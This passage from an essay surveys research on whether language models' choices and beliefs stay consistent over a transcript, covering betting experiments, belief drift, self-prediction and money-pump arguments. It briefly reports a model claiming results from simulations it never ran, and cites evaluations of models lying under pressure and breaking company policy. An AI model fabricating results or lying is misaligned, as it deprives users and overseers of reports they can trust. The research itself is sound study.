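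The models' explanations do suggest that past results affect their choices. Hardly any of the people in Nottingham mentioned past results, but the models often wrote about winning back losses, and five of the six did so more often when they could choose their stakes. In a related investment game, GPT-4o mini gave "the need to recover from the previous loss" as its reason for setting a target. These remarks are a reason to run the clean test, which would compare a model that has fallen to $55 after four losses with one that starts at $55, with the odds stated in both prompts.

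### Losses on paper

An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when they sell. The economist Alex Imas argued in 2016 that this difference explains why human gamblers take more risk after some losses and less after others. They take more after a paper loss, because they can still hope to get back to where they started, and less once the loss is realised. This contrast is promising for studying separability because a paper loss and a realised loss of the same size can leave someone with equal wealth.

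Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They described earlier gains and losses of various sizes to the models, some still open and some settled, and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. They pooled more than 53,000 valid wagers from 25 models.

The models reacted to the descriptions, but not as people do. They wagered more when the described paper loss was large than when they had broken even on paper, and less when it was small. They also wagered more after larger realised losses than after a small one, whereas people become more careful after realised losses.

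These comparisons change the stakes as well as the past, since someone who has lost a large sum has less money than someone who has lost a small one. Comparing a paper loss with a realised loss of the same size would test separability. Walsh and Barkett didn't estimate that difference directly, because they measured the two kinds of loss against different baselines. To put the two investors in the same position, the wording would also have to specify that their remaining holdings carry the same risk. An investor with a paper loss usually still owns the shares, which may rise or fall again, while one who has sold them doesn't face that risk.

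The researchers also examined the internal activity of a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They averaged this activity over prompts about settled outcomes and over matching prompts about open ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In 91% of new pairs, the activity for the settled prompt was further along this direction than the activity for the open one. The same was true in 81% of pairs that asked for a wager or an investment. The model's activity therefore reflects whether an outcome is open or settled.

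They then pushed the model's activity along this direction while it was choosing a wager. If the model used the distinction to set its wagers, pushes towards "settled" and "open" should have moved them in opposite directions. The median change was zero for every strength and direction they tried, and the average wager rose slightly whichever way they pushed. They tested only one layer of one small model, so another part of the model may still use the distinction. But the result shows why separability needs a test of choices, because a model's activity can reflect a difference in its past that doesn't affect what it chooses.

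### Why a changed choice is not yet a broken plan

Only the geography quiz provides strong evidence of a breach of separability. The $0.53 million effect in the investment exercise may be another breach, but it is small, opposite in direction to the human effect, and confounded with a threat to the model's job. The response to a division's results is learning, and the stock options and shrinking balances change the stakes, so those results don't establish a breach.

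None of these results by itself shows dynamic inconsistency, because that depends on what the agent preferred before it acquired its past. Machina's mother responded to the first toss as she had planned, and Gemma's tendency to keep its own answers could be similar. Gemma was inconsistent only if it would have preferred in advance to judge the question afresh rather than stand by whatever it said first. Kumaran and colleagues did not measure that preference, and the other experiments have similar gaps.

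Even when a study finds that the past has no effect on people's choices, they may still break their plans. Many of the Nottingham volunteers showed the common ratio effect. They also seem to have respected separability, in which case they must have violated either dynamic consistency or reduction, but we can't tell which from their choices after the squares.

The closest result to a broken plan comes from the investment game that Lee and colleagues ran alongside the slot machine. Some prompts asked the models to set a target for their winnings. Counting only targets stated outright, the models raised their targets during play in about 25% to 37% of these games. A model that raises its target from $150 to $200 may have abandoned a plan to stop at $150, or it may have planned to aim for $150 and then reconsider. The results can't distinguish between these because nobody asked the models at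 the start what they would do on reaching their target.

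## Do models choose later as they would have planned to?

Testing whether a model keeps to its plans requires asking it before the game starts what it would choose, then letting it play. If the whole transcript counts as the state, a model can choose differently in the arrival and control transcripts without being inconsistent, but departing from its plan is still inconsistent. Both the possibility of getting through stage one and the transcript that would result are foreseeable before the stage runs, so the plan can account for any effect that transcript should have on the choice.

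A similar rule applies to beliefs. An agent that expects to be less confident tomorrow, on average, should already be less confident today.

### When today's prediction disagrees with tomorrow's

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, turn this into a condition that any program can meet or fail if it makes predictions and updates them. Let Y be the event to predict and z the information that arrives first:

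P(Y) = Σ_z P(z) × P(Y after z)

The left side is the program's current prediction, and the right side is the average of the predictions it will actually make after updating, weighted by its current forecast of what it will see. Reason and colleagues call a program coherent when the two sides agree. The condition applies to one history, one event and one update at a time, so a program can meet it for one question and fail it for another.

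Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to a drug working and a 60% chance to tomorrow's trial report being favourable. It will raise its estimate that the drug works to 70% if the report is favourable and lower it to 20% if it isn't. The weighted average of these later estimates is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, which doesn't match today's 60%. If the later estimates were 80% and 30% instead, the average would be 60% and the model would be coherent. The two later estimates belong to different transcripts and may differ as much as the evidence warrants, as long as their weighted average equals today's estimate.

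A trader who knows how the model will react can guarantee that the model loses money. Suppose the model has 110 and trades at its own prices.

| The model's trades | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Today, buys a ticket that pays 100 if the drug works | −60 | −60 |
| Today, sells a ticket that pays 50 if the report is favourable | +30 | +30 |
| Tomorrow, pays out on the report ticket | −50 | 0 |
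| Tomorrow, sells a ticket that pays 100 if the drug works | +70 | +20 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

The two drug tickets then cancel out whether or not the drug works. The model has lost 10 of its 110 in wealth, or about 9%.

Reason and colleagues prove that the largest loss any set of trades can guarantee is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, where D is the largest gap between the probabilities that the current prediction and the average later prediction give to any event. Here D is 0.1, so the maximum is 0.1/1.1. The proof assumes that the agent will buy or sell any contract at the payoff it currently expects from it, and that its wealth, not counting the contracts it holds, always covers the largest possible payments on everything it has sold. Without the second assumption, the trader could keep raising the stakes and the loss would have no limit.

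### When does incoherence change a choice?

An incoherent agent can still choose well. Reason and colleagues check whether its choice would change if it replaced each current prediction with its average later prediction. If the gap between the two predictions is about the same for every option, their ranking hardly changes. The choice can change when the gap differs between options by more than the margin separating them.

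Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to the drug working and can consult one of two experts. The first will move that probability to either 90% or 10%, which the model treats as equally likely. The second will move it to 95% whatever the expert says. The model chooses the expert who will reduce its uncertainty more, measured by entropy in bits. Its entropy is 0.97 now and will be 0.47 after the first expert or 0.29 after the second, so it picks the second. But the second expert's answer gives it no information, because the probability will be 95% regardless.

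If we start from the average later prediction instead, the model picks the first expert. The average for the first expert is 50%, which has an entropy of 1, so the reduction is 0.53. For the second expert, the average is already 95%, and the reduction is zero. For a coherent agent, the two calculations always give the same answer.

In an experiment with eight kinds of approximate neural-network model, Reason and colleagues found that these two calculations picked different data on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Their measure of incoherence tracked the distortion in the first calculation but did not predict how much a changed choice would worsen the result. That depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

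They also tested Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves), linear regression and programs that predict from tables of data, but no language models. TabPFN, a neural network that takes in new data by reading a longer input, may be the most relevant to language models. It made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight datasets. On all five datasets that involved sorting items into categories, it was at least ten times as incoherent as a simpler method that was generally less accurate. So a language model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its predictions will be coherent over time.

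### Do language models' beliefs drift?

Statisticians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed a model 50 coin flips and had it continue the list many times. The order of the flips carries no information, and the flips the model generates add no information about the coin. The probability it gives to heads, averaged over the continuations, should therefore be the same for a late flip as for the next one.

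Most models passed over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100. The models did worse when the list contained numbers from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models weren't learning from the examples in a Bayesian way. They also point out that a model with a small chance of going wrong at each step will probably go wrong somewhere in a long list. The failures over short lists are therefore better evidence of a general fault.

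In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly in one transcript, and read the probability of each option from the logits. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for coherence but doesn't prove it.

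Some of the early drift may come from the unusual task. The prompt asked for one answer per line and showed a sample list of mixed letters, which could suggest that the answers should vary. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's lists gave the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 78% when Kim and colleagues asked the question directly. When they started the list with five of the model's ordinary answers, accuracy returned to 78% and most of the drift disappeared. The early drift may therefore reflect uncertainty about what kind of list to write rather than a change in the model's answer to the question. Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift, so it isn't inherent to language models.

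Drift also appears when a model reasons in writing. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about forecasts, controversial opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and scored how strongly each step favoured one answer. They then fitted a line to predict the change in belief from the starting belief. If the line's slope is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% moves up by 5 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 30%. An agent that updates coherently should have a slope of zero on average, because if it can predict that it will become more confident, it should be more confident already.

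The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for controversial opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, none of the 18 slopes was clearly different from zero.

These models seem to grow more confident in their first opinion as they write, though some of the effect could be stylistic. People often start an argument tentatively and end it firmly, and a model that writes the same way would appear to gain confidence. He and colleagues found that human raters largely agreed with the scoring model, but the raters read the same text and would have had the same impression. Set-ups with steeper slopes also produced less accurate forecasts, which is a better reason to take the result seriously.

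Newer models do much better when they can reason and the problem states every probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told the model how likely each result was for each class, let it choose experiments one at a time, and asked for its updated probabilities after every result. They then compared the model with an exact Bayesian calculation.

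Without reasoning, all five models tested gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability after six experiments than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent on this version too.

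A model that follows Bayes' rule exactly is always coherent, so success in this experiment also means meeting the condition that Reason and colleagues set. Failure doesn't necessarily mean violating it, because errors can cancel out. In the drug example, Bayes' rule might require the model to move from 60% to 80% after one report or 30% after the other. A model that overreacted and moved to 90% or 15% would be wrong after either report, but it would still be coherent because its average would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%.

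Filbry and colleagues also had models play twenty questions about animals, this time using each model's own judgements as the likelihoods. This tests whether a model's updates fit its own opinions, even if those opinions are wrong. Reasoning helped again, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

### Separate versions of one problem

A model's choices need a separate test from its beliefs, because even coherent beliefs wouldn't ensure that it keeps to its plans. In the two-stage game, an agent that knows the odds can still plan to gamble and then take the sure sum. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can also act faithfully on beliefs that break the rules of probability.

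Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) worked out how to do this with people. They split the common ratio problem into a chain of versions. Each version differs from the next in one respect, which shouldn't affect people's choices if they follow a particular rule. If people choose differently in two neighbouring versions, they have broken the rule for that pair. Comparing only the first and last versions would show that people violate independence, but not which rule they break.

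Bleichrodt and colleagues later applied the same idea to unknown probabilities. Their 157 participants could win €10 by betting on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200. Of these cards, 66 were red and the other 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Odd-numbered and even-numbered cards had the same mix of colours. Participants first named one colour for an odd card and one for an even card. Naming blue for odd and yellow for even guaranteed 67 winning cards, however many were blue.

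They then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. If it was odd, a bet on red had exactly 33 winning cards out of 100, while a bet on blue could have anywhere from 1 to 67. The guarantee was gone, so someone who dislikes unknown odds would be tempted to switch to red. Each person also made a separate bet on a bag of 100 cards, 33 of them red, with no odd or even stage. This showed what they would choose without the history.

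Of the 51 participants who disliked unknown odds, 22 had chosen one of the guaranteed combinations. After learning the signal, 17 of those 22 switched to red and 4 kept their original choice. Of all 51, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability.

The participants didn't know they would get a second choice, so their first answers show which plan they wanted, not what they expected to do later. The experiment also can't distinguish naive agents from sophisticated ones, because no one had a chance to plan around a change of mind.

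Another 43 participants named red for both kinds of card, which gave them 66 winning cards instead of 67. Most of these people will name red again later and so appear to keep their plan, but they were never tempted to break it. If their choices don't count as evidence of dynamic consistency, the share of participants who satisfied the rule falls from 66% to 39%. A model that always takes the sure sum would also pass a test of whether it keeps its plans.

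### Four transcripts for the two-stage game

The same method needs four transcripts for a language model, each in a fresh conversation.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| One-shot choice | "Choose between A, 3,000 for sure, and B, an 80% chance of 4,000." |
| Choice after surviving | "A game had a 75% chance of ending after stage one and paying nothing. Stage one has run, and the game goes on. Choose between A, 3,000 for sure, and B, an 80% chance of 4,000." |
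| Advance commitment | "A game has a 75% chance of ending after stage one and paying nothing. If it goes on, you get either A, 3,000 for sure, or B, an 80% chance of 4,000. Stage one has not run yet. Choose A or B now. You cannot change your choice later." |
| Scaled-down choice | "Choose between A, a 25% chance of 3,000, and B, a 20% chance of 4,000." |

Separability connects the first two versions, dynamic consistency the middle two, and reduction the last two. If a model gambles 22% of the time in the one-shot choice and 65% of the time in the scaled-down choice, the rate must change between some pair of adjacent versions, and the model breaks the rule that connects that pair.

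| One-shot | After surviving | Commitment | Scaled-down | What the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 65% | 65% | 65% | The past changes the choice, and the plan survives |
| 22% | 22% | 65% | 65% | The model abandons the plan it would have chosen |
| 22% | 22% | 22% | 65% | The model treats a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same chances |
| 22% | 40% | 65% | 65% | The past changes the choice, but not enough to keep the plan |

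As before, if the transcript counts as the state, the choices in the top row are consistent, but those in the second and fourth rows are not. The model in the third row keeps to its plan, and its only fault is valuing the same final probabilities differently when they come in stages.

Random sampling can produce a pattern like the one in the second row. The model from the first section that samples its answers but obeys expected utility would gamble 38% of the time when committing in advance and 12% after surviving. It seems to abandon its plan, but it prefers the sure sum at every stage. Such noise can't produce the table's change from above 50% to below 50%.

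The transcript for the choice after surviving shouldn't contain the model's answer to the commitment question, since the model may stick to an answer it can see, as Gemma 3 did in the geography quiz. Another version that includes the answer would show how much seeing the plan affects the choice. If a model that planned to gamble does so 22% of the time without the record and 65% of the time with it, it is much more likely to follow its plan when it can read it. This could be resolute choice or just repetition. An experimenter could separate the two by inserting the opposite answer and checking whether the model follows that too.

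Bleichrodt and colleagues could observe each participant only after the signal that actually came up, so they had to assume that someone who saw an odd card would have chosen in the same way after an even one. A test on a model doesn't need this assumption, because the experimenter can copy the transcript before the signal is drawn and continue it with each possible signal.

### What models predict about themselves

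No study of language models seems to use all four versions. Several studies ask models to predict their own behaviour and then check the predictions, which is a related but different test. Sophisticated and naive agents would both commit to the gamble if they could. Without a commitment, both would take the sure sum, but only the sophisticated agent would predict this, while the naive agent would expect to gamble. A full test should therefore ask the model which option it would commit to and which it expects to take without a commitment.

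The closest existing experiment to a test of plans is in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). They gave models 196 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and let them reason before choosing, ten times per dilemma. They also asked the models to predict, without any reasoning, what they would choose after reasoning. As a baseline, they had the models choose without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its choices without reasoning were.

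So at the start of a transcript, GPT-5.2 has some information about what it will choose at the end. The model may be doing a quick version of the reasoning and reporting the result, which needn't involve knowledge of itself. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis, much as written reasoning would.

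Naphade and colleagues also report that, across their tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found almost no such advantage. They compared predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving way to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates of a behaviour.

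| What the prediction came from | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact test questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the exact test questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

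A model's account of itself was therefore no better a guide than its account of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar's result deserves more weight on self-knowledge, because Naphade and colleagues made no comparison with a generic agent. The two studies also involved different predictions, and anticipating one choice in a dilemma already in the transcript is easier than estimating how often one gives way across a whole school subject.

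The pushback evaluation is almost a test of whether models follow their plans. A model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the model keeps or drops its answer. When asked in advance, Llama 3.3 70B predicted for every subject that it would never drop a correct answer, but the rate at which it did so varied by subject. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

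Llama's mistake could have two causes. It may always prefer to give way to users who object but forecast this badly, in which case its preferences are consistent. Or it may prefer in advance to keep correct answers and then prefer to drop them once someone objects, which would be dynamic inconsistency. A commitment question would help distinguish the two. Before the exam, the experimenter could offer the model a binding rule that submits its first answer whatever the user says later. If the model accepts the rule for questions on which it would otherwise give way, then giving way without the rule departs from the plan it preferred. This inference holds only if the objection carries no information about the right answer and the model is told so in advance. Otherwise, it might give way because it has learned something.

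## When can a trader profit from choices that depend on the transcript?

An agent that ranks its options one way when planning and another way when it reaches the choice may pay to change its plan, then pay again to change it back. In the two-stage game, a trader can build a money pump from these two payments.

### Paying twice for the same plan

Suppose the trader runs the game with the earlier agent that distorts probabilities, and the agent starts with the plan to take the sure 3,000 if the game goes on. Before stage one, it values this plan at 870 and the plan to gamble at 1,040, so it pays 10 to switch to the gamble. If the game goes on, it considers only what lies ahead and values the gamble at 2,800, so it pays another 10 to switch back to the sure 3,000.

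| | Game ends at stage one | Game goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Before stage one, pays to switch to the gamble | −10 | −10 |
| On arrival, pays to switch back | No offer | −10 |
| Payoff from the game | 0 | 3,000 |
| Total | −10 | 2,980 |
| Total if it had refused both switches | 0 | 3,000 |

The trader risks nothing, because they owe the agent 3,000 in exactly the cases where they would have owed it anyway. They could also charge more, because the agent would pay almost 170 for the switch to the gamble and almost 200 for the switch back. That would leave the agent with about −170 or 2,630.

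Only a naive agent can be exploited this way. It makes the first payment because it expects to gamble. A sophisticated agent knows that it would switch back and gain nothing from the first payment, so it refuses. A resolute agent pays 10 and then gambles. It values this plan at 170 more than its old one, so the trader has made an ordinary sale. Machina's agent also pays only once, because when it reaches the choice it still takes the 75% risk into account and prefers the gamble.

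Text in the transcript keeps a language model from making the second payment, by recording either that it bought the gamble or the risk it came through. If the model reads that record and sticks to the gamble, it keeps its 10. If someone has deleted the record, the model sees the control transcript plus an offer to switch, and it will probably pay for the sure sum. Gemma 3's habit of standing by an answer it could see, which was a fault in the geography quiz, would save a model money here.

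### A price that moves for no reason

In other cases, the trader makes money because the model's choices depend on the transcript. Suppose a model will buy or sell a ticket at the price it quotes, and the ticket pays 100 if some claim is true. The model quotes 50, and the trader buys a ticket. The trader then adds text irrelevant to the claim, such as a few paragraphs about an unrelated company, and asks again. The model quotes 60, and the trader sells the ticket back.

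The model has received 50 and paid 60, so it has lost 10 whether or not the claim is true. If it had ignored the added text, it would have lost nothing.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the chances that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges, and treated the answers as betting odds. Text irrelevant to returns could increase a trader's guaranteed profit by an order of magnitude. Nobody could actually trade on these forecasts, so the profits only measure how inconsistent the answers are with one another.

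A change in price is harmless if the new text is evidence and the possible later prices average out to the current one. If a trial report is equally likely to move the price from 50 to 60 or to 40, a trader who buys at 50 before reading it gains 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time. A trader who had read the report in advance would do better, but as Gustafsson notes, losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality.

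Text like the trader's may have appeared alongside true claims in training, but it is no longer evidence of truth once the trader chooses it. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about Ann and Bob.

The trader profits in both the two-stage game and the ticket trade because the agent's valuation shifts between two trades in a way that the trader can predict and cause, and that no new information justifies. In the two-stage game, the trader causes the shift by running stage one, which reveals nothing about the gamble when the agent gets through it. If the game ends at that stage, the trader still keeps the first 10. Machina's agent avoids exploitation because its response to the past keeps its valuation steady, whereas the ticket-selling model loses because its response shifts its valuation. Knowing that an agent responds to its history is therefore not enough to tell whether a trader can exploit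 it.

### Pumps for agents who look ahead

A sophisticated agent refuses to pay for a switch that it will later undo. Gustafsson has a pump for this agent too, the Independence Money Pump. With the numbers of the two-stage game, the agent starts with the gamble, and the trader announces all the offers in advance. The agent can pay 10 now to keep the gamble and make the trader go away. If it refuses and the game goes on, the trader will offer to swap the gamble for the sure 3,000 for free.

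1. On arrival, the agent would accept the free swap, because it values the sure sum at 3,000 and the gamble at 2,800.
2. It knows this at the start. Refusing to pay therefore leads to the sure sum, a plan it values at 870.
3. Paying 10 secures the gamble, which is worth 1,040 − 10 = 1,030 to it.
4. It pays.

The agent could have had the same gamble for free by refusing both offers, so it is 10 worse off in every case. Frieda was willing to pay the same kind of fee to commit herself to her gamble. The trader never has to provide the sure sum, because expecting the later offer is enough to make the agent pay.

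The naive agent does better here. It refuses to pay because it expects to keep the gamble, and it later accepts the free swap, so it changes its mind without losing anything.

| Agent | Two paid switches | Pay now or face a free swap |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Loses 10 or 20 | Loses nothing |
| Sophisticated | Loses nothing | Loses 10 |
| Resolute | Pays 10 for a plan it prefers | Loses nothing |

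So the trader needs to know both what the agent prefers and how far ahead it looks. A trader who guesses wrong makes no money.

The dean can use the same trick on a professor with foresight. In the original routine, this professor sees that the last trade would return them to the full professorship with less money, so they take the assistant professorship and stop. The dean should instead start by asking for $20 to leave the professor alone. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap their full professorship for the associate one, and if they refuse that, for the assistant one.

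The professor prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, so they would accept the last offer. That makes the offer before it a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate post. The opening offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. They prefer the full professorship less $20, so they pay $20 for a contract they already had. Gustafsson extends the series of offers until the professor pays more than $1 million, assuming that small payments don't change the preferences.

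A well-known weakness of reasoning backwards is that it relies on predictions about what the agent would do after an irrational choice, when it may well be irrational again. Gustafsson avoids this problem by having the agent pay at the first offer, which ends the trading. The argument then assumes only that the agent trusts its own rationality at points it can reach without making a mistake.

Another objection is that the professor couldn't have kept the contract for free, because they were bound to accept a later offer. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible for someone with these preferences. But the professor couldn't keep the contract for free only because their preferences are circular, so the argument counts against the preferences.

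### Can a resolute agent defend itself?

Being resolute protects an agent from all these pumps, but Gustafsson examines six proposals from the literature and argues that there is no rational way to be resolute.

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its current preference | Choosing what you prefer less, all things considered, is irrational |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to give up its preferences to escape, they were at fault |
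| It becomes unable to deviate | Making a plan doesn't remove any abilities, and binding oneself would be an extra option that the tree doesn't contain |
| It has a higher-order preference for being steadfast | This belongs with its ordinary preferences, which should already cover everything it cares about |
| It cares about keeping to its plans | Having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it |
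| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This doesn't stop the upfront pumps, and deviating isn't irrational if the agent doesn't prefer the plan |

The objection to acting against one's current preference raises Thoma's question of which preferences should be used to judge a choice. Gustafsson uses the agent's ranking of the options it still has. A resolute agent denies that this ranking settles what it should choose, so the objection will not persuade it without further argument.

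Gustafsson seems right about an agent that talks itself into liking its plan, but Machina's agent ranks complete lotteries the same way throughout, so it has no preferences to give up. Gustafsson would instead say that this agent is honouring a sunk cost, so the disagreement is again about separability.

Software can be made unable to deviate, for example if a deployer submits a model's first answer automatically. As Gustafsson says, this changes the decision problem, and a trader who controls the problem could attach a cost to it. Making deviation impossible is still good practical advice for the deployer, who doesn't have to preserve the trader's decision tree.

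Caring about a plan for its own sake is harder to defend, as Broome's view of intentions suggests, unless the plan is also a promise to a user.

A trader's profit doesn't depend on whether resolute choice is rational. If a model reads in the transcript that it bought the gamble and then keeps it, the trader can't collect the second fee, however poor the model's reasons are. Gustafsson's objections would help the trader only if they also implied that models won't be resolute.

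### Never taking less than you turned down

Quoting a range instead of one price can protect a model from loss in the ticket trade. Suppose the model buys tickets only at 45 or less and sells them only at 55 or more. After the irrelevant text, it buys at 52 or less and sells at 62 or more. A trader who buys at 55 before the text and sells back at 52 after it loses 3. If the range had moved to 57 and 67, the trader would have gained 2. Dragonevskiy restates the general condition that a set of ranges avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits inside all of them.

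At a price of 50, this model prefers neither the ticket nor the money, and it still has no preference at 51. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete, so they violate the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries.

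A trader might try to exploit the gap by swapping the agent's egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and lose a dollar. It can avoid the loss by following a simple rule that Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. Having given up the egg, the agent won't accept the egg less a dollar, so it keeps the album.

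This rule breaks separability. An agent choosing between the album and the egg less a dollar may take either if the offer is fresh, but only the album if it has already given up the egg. Dependence on the past protects the agent, as it does in the two-stage game. A language model can follow the rule only if its transcript still shows what it turned down.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance, and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because the agent prefers X to Y. This goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then it also prefers X to Z, so turning down X could only have led to something worse. An agent that reasoned backwards would have taken X and never faced this choice.

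Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the idea to problems that involve chance. The agent may pick any plan it currently finds acceptable, unless another currently acceptable plan strictly beat it at an earlier point. Petersen proves that sophisticated agents who follow this rule never end up with a plan strictly worse than another they could have had. The same holds for naive agents, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.

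Gustafsson has a pump for incomplete preferences as well, designed for cautious agents that respect separability. The trader announces four offers to the owner of the egg, each of which comes up only if the owner refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1, keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album, and pay $1.

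At the fourth offer, the owner might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the album less $1, with no chance of getting anything the owner prefers to the album, so a cautious owner takes the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again the owner might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with the egg less $2, with no chance of getting anything the owner prefers to the egg less $1, so a cautious owner accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg they already had.

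Thornley's rule blocks this money pump. An owner who has turned down the album won't later take the album less $1, and an owner who has refused to pay $1 won't later pay $2, so the owner can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson objects that the intact album is no longer available at the fourth offer, so having turned it down shouldn't matter. This objection is weaker here than against resolute agents. The owner has no preference between the remaining options and has to choose somehow, so the owner loses nothing by using the record to choose.

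A better objection is that Thornley's proof assumes traders announce their offers, and real traders seldom do. This does not matter if every offer is a swap for something the agent already holds. An agent that follows the rule never holds anything worse than what it has turned down, so it can always keep what it has.

Unexpected offers cause more trouble when chance is involved. Suppose an agent turns down $60 in favour of a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and someone unexpectedly offers it $50. Both $50 and nothing are worse than the $60 it turned down, so the rule excludes both. The agent should take the $50, but doing so breaks the rule. Thornley says that losses caused by ignorance of future offers needn't mean the agent's preferences are defective. This is a fair defence of the preferences, but it doesn't help someone who wants a rule for a model that could receive an unexpected offer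 in any message.

Petersen also considers whether an agent that faces unforeseen offers might come to behave as if its preferences were complete, because the rule excludes more options as the list of rejected ones grows. For problems without chance, Petersen proves that this doesn't happen at all if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the effect has a permanent limit that depends on how many options the agent can't compare with one another.

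### What every pump assumes

A money pump requires four conditions, and whether a trader can profit depends on which of them still hold when we count the whole transcript as the agent's state or as the outcome it values.

| What the trader needs | Transcript as state | Transcript as outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stable dispositions at each offer | Fails for preferences over payoffs, since each trade adds text and may change them | Holds for preferences over whole transcripts |
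| Knowledge of those dispositions | Harder to get, since the trader must know the choice at each transcript that the trades create | Equally hard to get |
| Control of the order of offers | Holds | Holds |
| A measure of loss that the agent accepts | Holds, since the agent still cares about payoffs | Fails, since the agent may value the transcript with the payments in it |

Suppose the dean learns the professor's three preferences from three separate conversations. If the transcript is the state, the dean can't assume that the professor will still make the third swap once the transcript shows two payments. But the model's weights don't change, so its choice probabilities given that exact transcript are fixed. A trader with access to the same model can run it on the same text beforehand to estimate how it will choose, which few human traders could do with a customer.

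If the transcript counts as the outcome, the trader can still collect the $60 but can't show that the agent is worse off by its own standards, because any policy maximises some utility function over transcripts. Gustafsson would reject this defence because it treats a contract as different only because of what else the agent could have had, and anyone whose money the model was spending would probably reject it too.

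Even when a model's choice probabilities are fixed, its individual choices vary. Suppose that, in the pump with two paid switches, it accepts each offer 88% of the time. The trader collects an average of 10.7 per game. But in 2.6% of games, the model buys the gamble, reaches the second stage and fails to switch back. The trader then owes an 80% chance of 4,000 instead of a sure 3,000, which costs 5.3 per game when averaged over all games. The trader still expects to make about 5.5 per game, but the profit is no longer guaranteed, and about one game in fifty ends in a loss of 990.

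The agent must also want each trade enough to pay for it. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats it as a requirement of rationality that if you prefer one thing to another, you would pay some amount to get it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a forum post, imagines an agent whose circular preferences are too weak to justify even the smallest possible payment. The agent would trade around the cycle for free any number of times, and the trader would earn nothing. The post concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one.

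Gustafsson's argument doesn't require such a trader to exist, because rational preferences shouldn't lead to a sure loss in any possible situation. But a company whose model handles money will care how likely the model is to meet such a trader and how much it could lose.

### How much could a trader take?

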